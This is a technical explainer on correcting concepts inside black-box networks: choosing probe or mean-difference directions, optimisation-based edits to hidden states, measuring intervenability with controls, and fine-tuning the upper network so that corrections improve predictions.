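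Pahde and colleagues point out that classifier weights have another weakness because they depend on the scale of each number in the hidden state. If a network stored a concept in a number that ranged from 0 to 1,000 instead of 0 to 1, the classifier would need only a small weight for it. Moving the hidden state along the weights would then barely change the number that the concept changes most.

A further experiment fine-tuned three networks to stop relying on the timestamp, specifying a direction for each to avoid. In VGG16, the share of the prediction that came from the timestamp fell from 0.62 to 0.26 when the direction was the mean difference, but only to between 0.54 and 0.60 when it came from the weights of four kinds of linear classifier. Neither approach had much effect in the other two networks.

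The mean difference includes everything that differs on average between the two groups. If X-rays with edema are also brighter by 0.4 on average, the mean difference becomes (1.4, 0.4), and an edit along it adds brightness as well as edema.

| Direction of the edit | Step that raises the score by 1 | Change in edema | Change in brightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe weights | (0.5, −0.5) | +1 | −0.5 |
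| Mean difference, equal brightness | (1, 0) | +1 | 0 |
| Mean difference, edema images brighter by 0.4 | (1.4, 0.4) | +1 | +0.4 |

The covariance formula has the same problem with these images. Balancing the examples, as described for the probe's test data, removes the problem for any feature the developer thinks to balance.

### Tests of which direction changes the output

Most recent tests are on language models, where researchers call this kind of edit *steering*. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) starts with an idealized case where the concept adds the same vector to every hidden state. The mean difference recovers that vector, but the other methods the paper considers often do not. For example, one of them uses the direction in which hidden states vary most, which may be unrelated to the concept.

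Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested real models. They calculated a range of directions between a good reader and the mean difference:

(Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Here Δμ is the mean difference, Σ describes how hidden states vary within each group, and I is the identity matrix. A small λ gives a direction that cancels unrelated variation, as the weights (1, −1) did for brightness. As λ grows, the direction approaches that of Δμ. In the X-ray example, setting λ equal to the variance of the brightness gives (2, −1), and setting it to ten times that variance gives (11, −1).

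Sadeghi and Becker tried 13 values of λ, along with Δμ itself, on three language models and two concepts: whether a statement is true and whether a review is positive. They also measured how much each edit changed the model's predictions on unrelated sentences. They compared directions at equal levels of this change, so that a direction couldn't look better just by disrupting the model more.

In all six combinations of model and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the mean difference than the best direction for reading was. The best directions for reading had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. Reading worked best with λ close to the average variance of a number in the hidden state, while steering worked best with λ between 10 and 316 times that variance. For truthfulness, steering with a direction near the best one for reading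 had only 21% to 64% of the mean difference's effect.

For sentiment, however, steering along the best reader worked about as well as steering along the mean difference, and a direction between the two worked 27% to 56% better. That advantage shrank or disappeared when Sadeghi and Becker used matching texts for reading and steering. They also computed their readers with the formula above, and they caution that the results may not apply to trained probes.

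*CLaS-Bench* (2026) tests whether edits can make a model reply in a particular language, and it includes both kinds of reader. In early layers, a weak edit along the mean difference scored above 80%. Trained probes needed stronger edits beyond layer 10. Linear discriminant analysis, the formula above with λ = 0, exceeded 15% success only once across all layers and strengths.

A trained probe can still provide a good direction for editing a hidden state. *How Language Models Choose Sides* studied how Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct handles conflicting instructions, such as requests for both JSON and plain text. The direction that best separated the cases was calculated from group averages, but it had a steering score of only 0.156 and led to refusals and repetition. The average of four probes, each trained on a different conflict, scored 0.530, and no single probe accounted for the improvement. Averaging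 may cancel out what is specific to each conflict. The paper also gives a reason to check the output itself, because one edit along another probe's direction scored 0.276 even though 98.3% of the responses were stuck in repetition.

Steering along a probe's direction sometimes doesn't help. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) tried to correct a language model's mistakes on medical questions this way. In one experiment with 1,175 cases, all six settings lowered accuracy, by 0.4 to 3.0 percentage points. But correctness is a harder target than a concept such as edema, because a hidden state may show that an answer is likely to be wrong without containing the right one.

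For an image classifier, the mean difference is a better direction to try first than the probe's weights if the labeled examples are balanced. Calculating both and testing them on held-out images takes very little extra work. The developer corrects the same concepts along each direction, adjusts the strengths until both change the predictions for unrelated images by the same amount, and keeps the direction that brings the corrected predictions closer to the true labels.

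## Finding the edit by optimisation against the probe

The formula for the smallest edit works only when the probe's score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state. A probe with a hidden layer has no such formula, because the direction that raises its score fastest depends on the hidden state. Laguna and colleagues instead search for the edit in small steps for both kinds of probe.

Let c' be the list of concept values after the user's corrections. A probe's probability never quite reaches 1, so q(z') can't match a correction to "present" exactly. Laguna and colleagues instead look for the z' that minimizes

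λ L(q(z'), c') + d(z, z')

Here L is the concept loss and d is the distance between the two hidden states. The constant λ sets how much a matching reading counts relative to staying close to z.

### The search loop

1. Run h on the input to get z, and start with z' = z.
2. Calculate how the objective would change if each number in z' rose slightly. This list of slopes is the gradient. The weights of the network and the probe stay fixed.
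3. Move z' a small step in the direction that lowers the objective.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a step changes z' by less than a set tolerance, measured by adding up the absolute changes in its numbers, or until the search reaches a maximum number of steps.

Laguna and colleagues run the search on 512 test examples at once, and report that this takes seconds on a graphics processor. Their pseudocode applies the stopping rule to the whole batch, so all the searches stop together. Because the changes add up across the batch, a tolerance that suits one example is too strict for 512.

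The search uses Adam, a standard optimizer that scales the step separately for each number. Adam's first step moves every number by about the same amount, even those that hardly affect the probe. The distance term undoes most of this unnecessary movement, but only if the search runs long enough. With a linear probe for a single concept, the result is easy to check because the finished edit should be a multiple of w, as in the formula.

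### Concepts the user leaves alone

If a doctor corrects only edema, the other entries of c' still need values. Laguna and colleagues fill them with the probe's predictions for the unedited hidden state. If the probe gives an enlarged heart a probability of 0.5, for example, that entry of c' is 0.5, and the cross-entropy for that concept is smallest when the prediction stays at 0.5. This term therefore has zero gradient at the start. If the edema edit begins to shift the heart prediction, the term pushes it back toward 0.5.

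But the pull is fairly weak. Suppose both probes have weights of length 5, and a step that raises the edema score by 5 also raises the heart score by 3. The edema score starts at −3, d is straight-line distance, and λ is 0.8, Laguna and colleagues' usual value. Without a term for the heart, the search raises the edema reading to 0.75 and the heart reading from 0.5 to 0.92. With the term, the edema reading reaches only 0.69, and the heart reading still rises to 0.65. The pseudoinverse formula would have kept the heart reading at exactly 0.5.

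Filling in predicted values also preserves the probe's mistakes. If the probe wrongly predicts "no enlarged heart" and the doctor hasn't noticed, the loss penalises edits that change that prediction. A developer who wants another concept to change along with the corrected one can leave that other concept's term out of the loss.

### How far a given λ moves the hidden state

For a single concept and a linear probe, the search ends up moving along w, so λ only determines how far it goes. Take the edema probe again, with |w| = 5, a starting score of −3 (a probability of about 5%) and a target value of 1. Moving one unit along w raises the score by 5. If p is the probe's current probability, the concept loss falls at a rate of 5(1 − p) per unit moved, while the distance grows at a rate of 1. The edit stops where the two balance:

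5λ(1 − p) = 1

With λ = 0.2, the left side starts at 0.95, which is below 1, so no move lowers the objective and z' stays at z. The two sides balance at p = 0.5 when λ = 0.4 and at p = 0.75 when λ = 0.8.

The result is different if d is the squared distance. In that case, d grows at a rate of 2r, where r is the distance already moved, so the condition becomes 5λ(1 − p) = 2r. This rate is near zero when r is small, so even a low λ produces some edit.

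| λ | Final probability, plain distance | Final probability, squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.05 (no movement) | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| 1.6 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| 3.2 | 0.94 | 0.88 |

Laguna and colleagues specify the unsquared Euclidean distance. Programmers often use the square instead because it is easier to minimize, so anyone reusing the published code should check which one it computes before copying a value of λ.

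The length of the probe's weight vector, |w|, matters as much as λ. With the plain distance, an edit toward "present" ends at p = 1 − 1/(λ|w|), unless the reading was already higher. The reading therefore passes 50% only if λ|w| exceeds 2. If |w| is 2 instead of 5, λ = 0.8 takes the reading only to 0.375, so the probe still classifies edema as "absent" after the doctor has said it is present. Since each concept has its own weights, the same λ can move some concepts well past the boundary and leave others on the wrong side of it.

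The effect of λ also depends on whether the code sums or averages the concept losses. With the 85 animal attributes, averaging divides each loss's weight by 85. At λ = 0.8 and with the plain distance, |w| would then have to exceed 106 for correcting a single concept to move the hidden state at all. The safest approach is to read the probe again after each search, and to raise λ or set a separate weight for any concept that has not reached its corrected value.

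### What happens when λ, the probe or the distance changes

Laguna and colleagues describe λ = 0.8 as an average case and did not tune it. They tried the five values in the table on ordinary networks for the artificial data and the animal pictures. On both, corrections improved predictions more as λ increased, and on the animal pictures they helped at every value.

The experiment favors a large λ partly because every correction in it was the true value from the dataset. People sometimes make mistakes, and a large λ imposes a wrong correction as strongly as a right one. It also moves the hidden state further from the states the network normally produces.

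A probe with a hidden layer did better than a linear one on both datasets, and by a large margin on the animals. The experiment doesn't show why. The more flexible probe may capture the concepts better. Or, because the true values of many animal attributes together nearly identify the species, it may just be better at turning them into a hidden state typical of that species.

Switching to the cosine distance, which measures the angle between two hidden states and ignores their lengths, made corrections help the ordinary networks visibly less on the artificial data. On the animal data, corrections slightly lowered the AUROC for the species. Networks that Laguna and colleagues had fine-tuned for corrections responded as well as before. The researchers suggest choosing a distance that suits the hidden states of the particular network.

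One likely reason for the poor result is that the search can scale up a hidden state without increasing the cosine distance. Suppose w·z is 1 and the constant b is −4, so the score is −3. Multiplying every number in z by 5 raises the score to 1, and multiplying by 50 raises it to 46, but the cosine distance is zero in both cases. The search can therefore end at a hidden state far larger than usual, and the upper part of the network may respond badly to it.

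### Fixing a radius instead of a penalty

With λ, the developer doesn't know in advance how large an edit will be. The developer can instead set a limit ε on how far each number in the hidden state may move, and find the edit within that limit that gives the best probe reading. Canby and colleagues tested such edits on BERT, using methods that other researchers had developed to attack image classifiers.

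The simplest is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It calculates the gradient of the probe's loss once and moves every number by ε in the direction that favors the new value. For the linear probe in the previous section, with w = (3, 4), b = 0 and z = (−1, 0), an ε of 0.5 gives z' = (−0.5, 0.5) and raises the score from −3 to 0.5.

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each one. Whenever a number has moved further than ε from its original value, PGD sets it back to the limit. With a linear probe, the signs of the gradient never change, so PGD ends at the same point as FGSM if its steps together are large enough to reach the limit. The extra steps matter for probes with hidden layers, which Canby and colleagues used. They ran PGD for 40 steps and also tried AutoAttack, which combines several attacks and adjusts the step size automatically.

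A fixed radius ε limits how far each number can change, but it may be too small to guarantee that the probe will output the corrected value. FGSM also uses the full radius when a much smaller edit would be enough, and moves a number with a weight of 0.001 as far as one with a weight of 3. In a hidden state of 768 numbers, changing each by 0.1 moves the state a Euclidean distance of about 2.8. Canby and colleagues tried radii from 0.005 to 5 and found that larger ones changed the target concept more fully but disturbed other information more.

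### Searching with no limit on distance

Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021), in *What if This Modified That?*, start from z and lower the probe's loss with Adam. They use no radius or penalty, but the learning rate (0.0001) is small enough that z' tends to stay near z. They stop when the loss has not improved for 5,000 steps in a row, though in brief trials waiting for as few as 50 steps gave similar results. A single edit took less than a minute, and running 80 at once cut the average to under a second per edit.

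Their probes predict distances and depths in a sentence's grammatical structure, so the loss has a minimum that the search can reach. For a concept coded 0 or 1, the cross-entropy can always fall a little further, so the same stopping rule could let the search run for a very long time. With a linear yes-or-no probe, Adam also moves every number in the activation at about the same rate, much as FGSM does, and because the loss has no term for distance from the original activation, nothing pulls back the numbers that barely affect the probe. A developer who uses this method for concept corrections should at least stop the search when the probe reaches a chosen probability.

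### Searching for the concept that would fix a mistake

A developer can also search in the opposite direction, starting from the correct label and looking for the concepts that would have produced it. Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2021), in *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations*, give the example of a zebra that a network labels an African hunting dog. Their method might find that adding stripes would correct the label and that removing polka dots would also help.

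They first trained a linear classifier for each of 170 concepts, typically from 100 images with the concept and 100 without it, and kept the 168 that were at least 70% accurate on held-out images. Each classifier supplies a direction in the last hidden layer. The search changes only the amount aᵢ of each concept to add or remove, and minimizes

L(g(z + Σ aᵢvᵢ), y) + α|a|₁ + β|a|₂

Here, y is the correct label, L is the loss for the label, and vᵢ is the direction for concept i, scaled so that one unit is the largest amount found in the training examples. The term |a|₁ is the sum of the absolute amounts. It pushes most of them to zero so that the explanation includes only a few concepts. The term |a|₂ is the Euclidean length of the vector of amounts and discourages large ones.

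After each step, the method forces the amounts back into a realistic range. It can't add stripes to an image that already has them according to the classifier, or remove them from an image that has none. It also can't push a concept beyond the strongest example in the training images.

Abid and colleagues tested the method on networks with a known fault. In one case, every training picture of a dog also contained snow, so the network tended to misclassify dogs without snow. They report that the method could identify such a fault from a single misclassified picture.

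This search can't replace a concept correction, because it needs the label that the doctor is trying to find. But its objective includes g, so a successful search always changes the network's answer, whereas Laguna and colleagues' search uses only the probe and the distance. A developer with labeled images could therefore use Abid and colleagues' method beforehand to find out which concept directions affect the predictions. The bounds are also worth copying, since they would stop a correction from adding more edema than any real X-ray shows.

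### Edits that fool the probe

The search for a correction doesn't use g, so it finds whatever edit changes the probe's output most easily. The result can resemble an *adversarial example*, an image altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a classifier mislabel it.

Many small changes to a hidden state can add up to a large change in the probe's score. Suppose a hidden state has 768 numbers, each with a weight of 0.1 or −0.1 in the edema probe. Moving each number by 0.05 in the direction of its weight raises the score by 768 × 0.1 × 0.05, or about 3.8. A score of −3 becomes 0.84, and the probability the probe gives edema rises to 70%. Suppose also that g detects edema from only one of these numbers, which is higher by 2 in X-rays with edema. The edit moves that number by a fortieth of that difference, so the prediction hardly changes.

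Tucker and colleagues acknowledge that their method resembles adversarial attacks but argue that its purpose is different. Attacks are designed to make a model wrong, whereas Tucker and colleagues choose sentences with two valid readings and move the hidden state from one reading to the other. They add that an edit that changes the probe's output but not the model's is still informative, because it shows that the two rely on different features. This is a good defense of the method as a research tool, but it is little help to a doctor, who needs the prediction to respond to a correction.

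In "The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling", the missing verb can be "was", if only the dog is falling, or "were", if both are. Tucker and colleagues took 243 sentences of this form and edited BERT's hidden states to match one grammatical structure or the other. When they used a three-layer probe that predicts how far apart two words are in the structure, edits toward the plural reading made plural verbs more likely in layers 6 to 14, among others. Edits through a probe for each word's depth in the structure had no consistent effect, although that probe was also accurate. The three-layer probe worked better than a linear one for the same distances, which agrees with what Laguna and colleagues found on images. So a more flexible probe does not necessarily lead to edits that change only the probe's output, even though it gives the optimisation more ways to do that.

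Tucker and colleagues then repeated the experiment on a version of BERT trained to answer questions. In one test, the model was given the sentence "The smart women and rich men who were desperate bribed the judge" and asked who was desperate. The probes were accurate, and the edited hidden states had the intended structure according to the probe. Yet the answers barely changed, and the choice of layer affected them more than the choice of structure did. Tucker and colleagues suggest that this model doesn't use grammatical structure to answer questions, but say that they can't prove it.

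The other possibility is that the model uses a copy of the information that the edit missed. AlterRep addresses this problem by editing along several directions. *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (2022) instead proposes the *dropout probe*, which is trained with a different random part of the hidden state masked in each batch. Because any one copy might be masked, the probe learns to use them all, and an edit through it should change them all. The results were consistent over a wide range of dropout rates.

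Such a probe will also use any correlated feature, such as an enlarged heart, which is a drawback for concept corrections and makes it more important to balance the examples first.

The same uncertainty applies to the chest X-rays. Corrections may have failed there because the ordinary network makes little use of the findings, or because the edits missed the features that g relies on. A developer can try to find out which by making the same corrections through a dropout probe and along the mean difference. If either one improves the predictions on held-out images, the network does use the concept and the original edits missed the features that matter. If neither does, the network probably makes little use of the concept, and a better search is unlikely to help.

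## Measuring whether interventions improve predictions

A match between the probe's reading and the doctor's correction shows only that the edit satisfied the probe. To find out whether corrections improve predictions, the developer needs held-out examples labeled with both the concepts and the right target. She supplies the true concept values, standing in for a doctor who never makes mistakes, and compares the predictions before and after. Other scores can't replace this test. Koh and colleagues concluded that a CBM's accuracy on concepts and on the target is not enough to tell how well it will respond to corrections.

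### The intervention curve

An *intervention curve* plots performance on the target against the number of corrected concepts. To plot the point for three concepts, the developer picks three at random for each test example, replaces the probe's readings for them with the true values, edits the hidden state and scores the new predictions. Laguna and colleagues score them by AUROC and the area under the precision-recall curve, and repeat the experiment with ten random seeds. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) plots accuracy against the number of corrected groups of concepts, so all the entries for wing color, for instance, change together.

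Most users will correct only a few concepts, so the left end of the curve matters most to them. In that paper, CBMs that pass on only zeros and ones started far below the paper's own models and improved much more slowly over the first few corrections, although they reached high accuracy once most groups were correct.

The curve also depends on which concepts are corrected first. On the bird photographs, *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) found that halving a CBM's error took 43 corrections in random order, but only 12 when the concepts with the most uncertain predictions were corrected first. Laguna and colleagues tested a similar rule on black-box networks. They give each concept a weight of about 1/|p − 0.5|, where p is the probe's probability, and pick concepts at random in proportion to these weights. A concept with a probability of 0.45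 has a weight of 20 and one with 0.95 has a weight of 2.2, so the first is nine times as likely to be picked first. This rule made the curve steeper for the animal pictures. It made no difference on the artificial data, where all concepts are about equally hard to predict and equally useful.

*A Closer Look* also tried starting with the concepts the model had predicted worst. This worked exceptionally well, but it requires the true values of all the concepts, which nobody has when the model is in use. Curves are therefore comparable only if they use the same order, and a user must be able to follow that order for them to be realistic.

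Corrections sometimes make predictions worse. *SL-CBM* (2026) reports that corrections on the bird photographs made a post hoc CBM less accurate. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) found that an ordinary CBM's error can rise when a user corrects several concepts, and attributes this to leakage.

An average over many orders can hide this kind of harm. If five corrections raise the loss in half of the orders and lower it by more in the other half, the average curve still shows an improvement. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) follows each order separately. It corrects 50 bird concepts in 512 random orders and records the change in loss once all 50 are correct, the largest rise at any point before that, and the share of orders in which the loss ever rises above its starting value. The last two are more relevant to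 a doctor, who follows one order and may stop at any point.

### Intervenability as an expected fall in loss

Laguna and colleagues condense the comparison into one number, *intervenability*, which is the average fall in the target loss when someone makes corrections. Write ℓ for the target loss and E for the average over test examples and over possible corrections. For a CBM, intervenability is

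E[ℓ(g(ĉ), y) − ℓ(g(c'), y)]

The first term is the loss with the predicted concepts ĉ, and the second is the loss with the corrected list c'. For a black-box network, the hidden state takes the place of the concepts:

E[ℓ(g(z), y) − ℓ(g(z'), y)]

Here z' is the hidden state that the search in the previous section finds for c'. The value for a black-box network therefore depends on the probe, the distance and λ as well as the network. A low value may mean only that λ was too small to move the hidden state.

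Both formulas also depend on the *intervention strategy* π, the rule for choosing c'. The random strategy picks k concepts at random, sets them to their true values and leaves the rest as predicted. In a study with real users, the users' corrections replace π. If ℓ is the cross-entropy and π corrects k random concepts, intervenability is the drop between 0 and k on a curve of average loss against the number of corrected concepts.

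A curve of AUROC can look different from a curve of the cross-entropy loss, because AUROC depends only on how the network ranks the examples. Suppose corrections raise the probability of "finding" from 0.6 to 0.9 for every X-ray that has one, and lower it from 0.4 to 0.1 for every X-ray that doesn't. The loss falls from 0.511 to 0.105, but the AUROC stays at 1.

Intervenability measures how much corrections reduce the loss, so it can favor a worse model. If corrections cut one network's loss from 1.0 to 0.5 and another's from 0.4 to 0.2, the first has the higher intervenability (0.5 against 0.2), although the second has the lower loss both before and after the corrections. Intervenability should always be reported next to the loss without corrections.

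### Cases that the average hides

For a single example, the cross-entropy is −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives the right class. Take three X-rays and make one correction to each:

| X-ray | p before | p after | Loss before | Loss after | Fall in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.916 | 0.223 | 0.693 |
| Second | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.105 | 0.163 | −0.057 |
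| Third | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.204 | 1.204 | 0 |

The intervenability is the mean of the last column, 0.212. It is positive even though the correction improved the prediction for only one patient and slightly worsened it for another.

A few large improvements can outweigh many small harms in the mean loss. Raising p from 0.01 to 0.10 lowers the loss by 2.303, which offsets about 40 cases like the second X-ray, even though the prediction may still be wrong. The developer should therefore report the share of harmed cases next to the mean. Almost any edit shifts p slightly, so it also helps to count separately the cases where a right answer became wrong.

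Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, report their results in this way. Their model is a bottleneck built on CLIP. It scores an image for each concept, does the same for each class name, and picks the class whose concept scores match best. To simulate corrections, they raise the scores of the concepts that an object detector finds in the image. One full step is the 90th percentile of the model's positive concept scores. They also tried overwriting all the scores with ones and zeros. On 5,790 bird photographs, the results were:

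| Edit | Accuracy | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled | Net change in right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5% | – | – | – |
| Half a step | 83.2% | 60.7% | 9.9% | +388 |
| One step | 77.2% | 61.1% | 17.8% | +44 |
| Two steps | 71.7% | 59.4% | 24.5% | −273 |
| Overwrite with ones and zeros | 58.6% | 54.4% | 40.1% | −1,032 |

The full step corrected about 833 answers and made about 789 correct ones wrong, so its effect barely shows in overall accuracy. The stronger edits fixed hardly any more mistakes than the half step, so nearly all of their extra effect was to introduce errors.

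Overwriting, the standard correction in a CBM, did the most harm here. Shi and colleagues note that it discards how strongly each concept appears and treats every concept the detector missed as absent.

### When a low value is not a fault

Laguna and colleagues describe two situations in which a good network should have low intervenability. In the first, the concepts have little to do with the target. For example, a correction about edema should have little effect on a network that predicts fractures. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* found nearly flat curves on two datasets of simple rendered objects, whose concepts predicted the target only weakly in a separate check.

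In the second, the hidden state already represents the concepts almost perfectly, so few cases need correcting and the average improvement is small even when the corrections work well. For example, if the probe is wrong about a concept in 2% of cases and correcting it lowers the loss by 0.5 in each of them, the average reduction over all cases is only 0.01.

A developer can check for the first by training a small model to predict the target from the true concept values. If it does little better than guessing, the concepts are the wrong ones for the task. She can check for the second by recalculating intervenability using only the examples where the probe's reading was wrong.

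Corrections did not help the ordinary network for chest X-rays, and neither explanation accounts for this. The findings are clearly relevant to the network's target, and the probe's readings contained plenty of errors to correct.

### Comparison with permutation importance

Intervenability resembles an older measure, *permutation importance*, which shows how much a model depends on one of its inputs. The developer shuffles that input's values among the examples, so they no longer help predict the target, and records how much the loss rises. *Model reliance*, which Fisher, Rudin and Dominici described in 2019, expresses the result as a ratio by dividing the loss with the shuffled values by the loss with the real ones.

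Laguna and colleagues point out that intervenability gives similar information if π replaces one concept with noise instead of its true value. The main difference is that intervenability subtracts the two losses instead of dividing them. If shuffling "edema" raises the loss from 0.50 to 0.60, the ratio is 1.2 and the intervenability is −0.10. If it raises the loss from 0.05 to 0.06, the ratio is still 1.2, but the intervenability is only −0.01.

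When interventions use true values, a concept can have high importance but zero intervenability. For example, if a CBM relies heavily on edema and always predicts it correctly, shuffling the edema values makes its predictions much worse, but correcting them changes nothing. A concept with high importance and low intervenability is therefore one the model uses and already predicts correctly. The model probably ignores a concept that scores low on both.

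To shuffle a concept in a black-box network, the developer would edit each hidden state to match another image's value for that concept. The loss might rise simply because the edit disrupted the hidden state, so the developer would need to compare the result with other edits of the same size.

### Controls for a fair test

The loss can also fall for reasons that have nothing to do with concepts. Suppose a network chooses between two classes, is always 99% confident and is wrong in one case out of five. Its average loss is 0.93. If editing the hidden state lowers its confidence to 80% without changing any answers, the loss falls to 0.50. This gives a high intervenability of 0.43, which any edit that lowered confidence by the same amount would also produce.

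Four controls help to rule out such explanations:

- *No edit.* The developer runs the whole procedure but requests the values that the probe already reads. The prediction should stay the same, and a gain points to an error in the code or the scoring.
- *A random direction of equal length.* She measures how far each correction moved the hidden state and moves it equally far in a random direction. If this helps as much, the benefit comes from disturbing the network.
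- *The wrong concept.* She edits a concept other than the one that needs correcting, again by the same distance.
- *Permuted labels.* She shuffles the concept labels, keeping the number of corrections the same, so that the corrections no longer match the images.

The random direction is the easiest control to beat because, in a hidden state of 768 numbers, a random step typically changes a linear probe's score by only about 4% as much as an equally long step along the probe's weights. An edit that pushes every image toward "abnormal", whichever finding it names, would easily beat this control. The wrong-concept control can detect such an edit, but only if different concepts favor different answers. When the target is whether an X-ray shows any finding, adding the fracture concept to the hidden state of an image with edema also gives the right answer, so this control can't distinguish the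 right concept from the wrong one even if the edits work perfectly.

Shi and colleagues shuffled which concept each label referred to, keeping the number of raised scores per image and the overall frequency of each concept the same. With half a step, accuracy on the birds was 53.5% with the shuffled labels and 83.2% with the real ones. On ImageNet, it was 81.1% and 87.1%. The benefit therefore depends on raising the scores of the right concepts. But the 30-point gap on the birds overstates the benefit, because the real labels raised accuracy by only 6.7 points compared with no edit, while the shuffled labels lowered it by 23.

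This control can't show whether the labels revealed information about the true class, because shuffling destroys that information too. For the training images, the detector searched only for concepts listed for the image's true class. If Shi and colleagues labeled the test images the same way, each correction contained a hint about the class.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, used a wider set of controls on a network that predicts the motion of two colliding discs. They edited its hidden state once to represent a different velocity for one disc, then let the network predict the next 12 steps. They compared its predictions with the correct path from a simulator. The controls included no edit, a random edit of equal length, an edit for the other disc and an edit at the wrong moment.

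For changes in velocity, the intended edit passed in two of three newly trained networks, and the random edit passed in none. The edits for the wrong disc and the wrong moment also gave the results expected of a specific effect.

For changes in position, the intended edit passed the basic accuracy test in all three development networks, but so did the random edit and no edit at all. The shifts may have been too small for the test to detect. None of the three networks passed the check that the effect was specific to the correct disc. Without the controls, passing in all three networks would have looked like stronger evidence than the two out of three for velocity.

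Liu and Chen also compare each control with the intended edit on the same examples and report how often the control does worse. They count each separately trained network, rather than each example, as one repeat of the experiment. Tests of concept corrections need to do the same, because testing one network on thousands of images can't establish whether the result would hold for another network trained the same way.

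## Fine-tuning the network so that concept edits change its output

If concept corrections barely improve a network's predictions on held-out data, as with the chest X-rays, the developer can train the upper part of the network, g, on edited hidden states. Laguna and colleagues call this fine-tuning for intervenability. It uses the same small set of examples, labeled with concepts and targets, that the developer used to train the probe.

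### The objective

The obvious approach, adjusting the network until its intervenability rises, could succeed just by making the uncorrected predictions worse. If the loss without corrections rose from 0.5 to 2.0 and the loss with them stayed at 0.5, intervenability would rise from 0 to 1.5.

To prevent this, Laguna and colleagues combine intervenability with the ordinary target loss. Subtracting β times the intervenability from the ordinary loss gives

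(1 − β) ℓ(g(z), y) + β ℓ(g(z'), y)

averaged over examples and random corrections. Training makes this as small as possible. The weight β is above 0 and at most 1. At β = 0.5, predictions from the original and edited hidden states count equally. At β = 1, the first term disappears and only predictions from edited hidden states count. The published experiments use β = 1.

### Why h stays frozen

The general form of the objective lets training change h as well as g. But changing h changes the hidden state of every input, so a probe trained on the old hidden states goes out of date. For each new version of h, the developer would have to retrain q, use it to search for every z' again, and only then calculate the loss and adjust the network.

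Laguna and colleagues avoid this three-level problem by freezing h. Each input's hidden state z then stays the same, so they can train q once and keep it. Other systems that use the same hidden states also keep working.

They present the frozen h and β = 1 as a single simplified setting, but a developer can choose them separately. Freezing h removes the nesting, and β = 0.5 would then require only one extra run of g per batch. If h were trainable, the nesting would remain even at β = 1, because z' depends on z.

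### One batch, step by step

The developer first trains q on the labeled examples. She then splits those examples at random into batches of 64 and does the following for each batch:

1. Run h to get each example's hidden state z, and run q to get its concept readings.
2. Draw c' by picking half of the concepts at random and replacing their readings with the true values. The other half keep the probe's readings. This means six or seven corrections for an X-ray with 13 findings, and 42 or 43 for an animal picture with 85 attributes.
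3. Starting from z, search for the edited hidden state z'.
4. Run g on z' and compare its prediction with the true target.
5. Adjust the weights of g slightly to reduce the loss, leaving h and q as they are.

Each pass through the data draws new random halves, so g trains on the same image with many different sets of corrections. For 13 findings, there are 1,716 ways to choose six.

Laguna and colleagues used these settings:

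| Stage | Settings |
|---|---|
| Training the probe | 150 passes through the data, stochastic gradient descent, learning rate 0.01 |
| Searching for the edit | λ = 0.8, Euclidean distance, Adam |
| Fine-tuning g | 150 passes, Adam, learning rate 0.0001, batches of 64 |

For ImageNet, they cut both the probe's training and the fine-tuning to 20 passes. The roughly 5,400 labeled X-rays make 85 batches, so 150 passes adjust g about 12,750 times, with a new search before each adjustment. Even so, fine-tuning on a pretrained backbone took between 10 minutes and an hour on GeForce RTX 2080 graphics cards, while training an X-ray or animal network from scratch took up to 10 hours.

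Correcting half of the concepts during training may not match how people will use the network. A doctor might correct one or two findings, but g was trained on hidden states with six or seven corrections. Drawing the number of corrections at random would cover both cases.

### Ordinary training on unusual inputs

At β = 1 with h frozen, the edited hidden state z' depends only on z, q, c', λ and the distance d, none of which involves the weights of g. The search for a given image and set of corrections therefore has the same solution throughout training. Laguna and colleagues write the objective as a minimization over both g and z', but the method is ordinary supervised training of g, with z' as the input and y as the label.

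On their artificial data, where g is a single layer, fine-tuning amounts to logistic regression on edited hidden states.

The one exception is when the intervention strategy π chooses concepts based on the network's current prediction, which their definition allows. Changing g would then change which concepts to correct. They corrected a random half of the concepts, a choice that doesn't depend on the prediction.

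Since the edits don't depend on g, the developer can compute them all before training. For the artificial data, storing 150 edited versions of 10,000 hidden states, each with 256 numbers, would take about 1.5 gigabytes. She could inspect the edits and discard those that missed their concept values, then try several versions of g on the same stored set. If she also randomly flips or rotates the images during training, she would need to choose the flips and rotations in advance, because they alter z.

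Nothing in the loss directly protects accuracy on unedited inputs. Examples that the search barely changes provide some protection. For instance, with |w| = 5, λ = 0.8 and the plain distance, correcting a single concept changes nothing if the probe already gives the true value a probability above 0.75. But when the probe is badly wrong about an image, g trains mostly on versions in which the edit has reduced the mistake. In use, g receives such images with the mistake intact unless someone corrects them. On the bird photographs, the fine-tuned network was visibly worse than the original when nobody made corrections. Laguna and colleagues attribute this to a weak association between the concepts and the hidden states.

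A β below 1 would address this directly. The developer can get the same effect by leaving the concepts uncorrected in a fraction 1 − β of the training cases. In those cases, the search has nothing to change and returns z itself, so g trains on the real hidden state.

### The upper part may learn to decode the edit

The corrections in training are the true concept values, which usually help to predict the target. The search writes those values into the hidden state in a regular way, along the probe's directions, and training rewards g for recovering them by any method. So g may come to rely more on the features that h already uses to represent edema, but it may also learn to recognize the traces that an edit leaves, whatever that part of the hidden state represented before.

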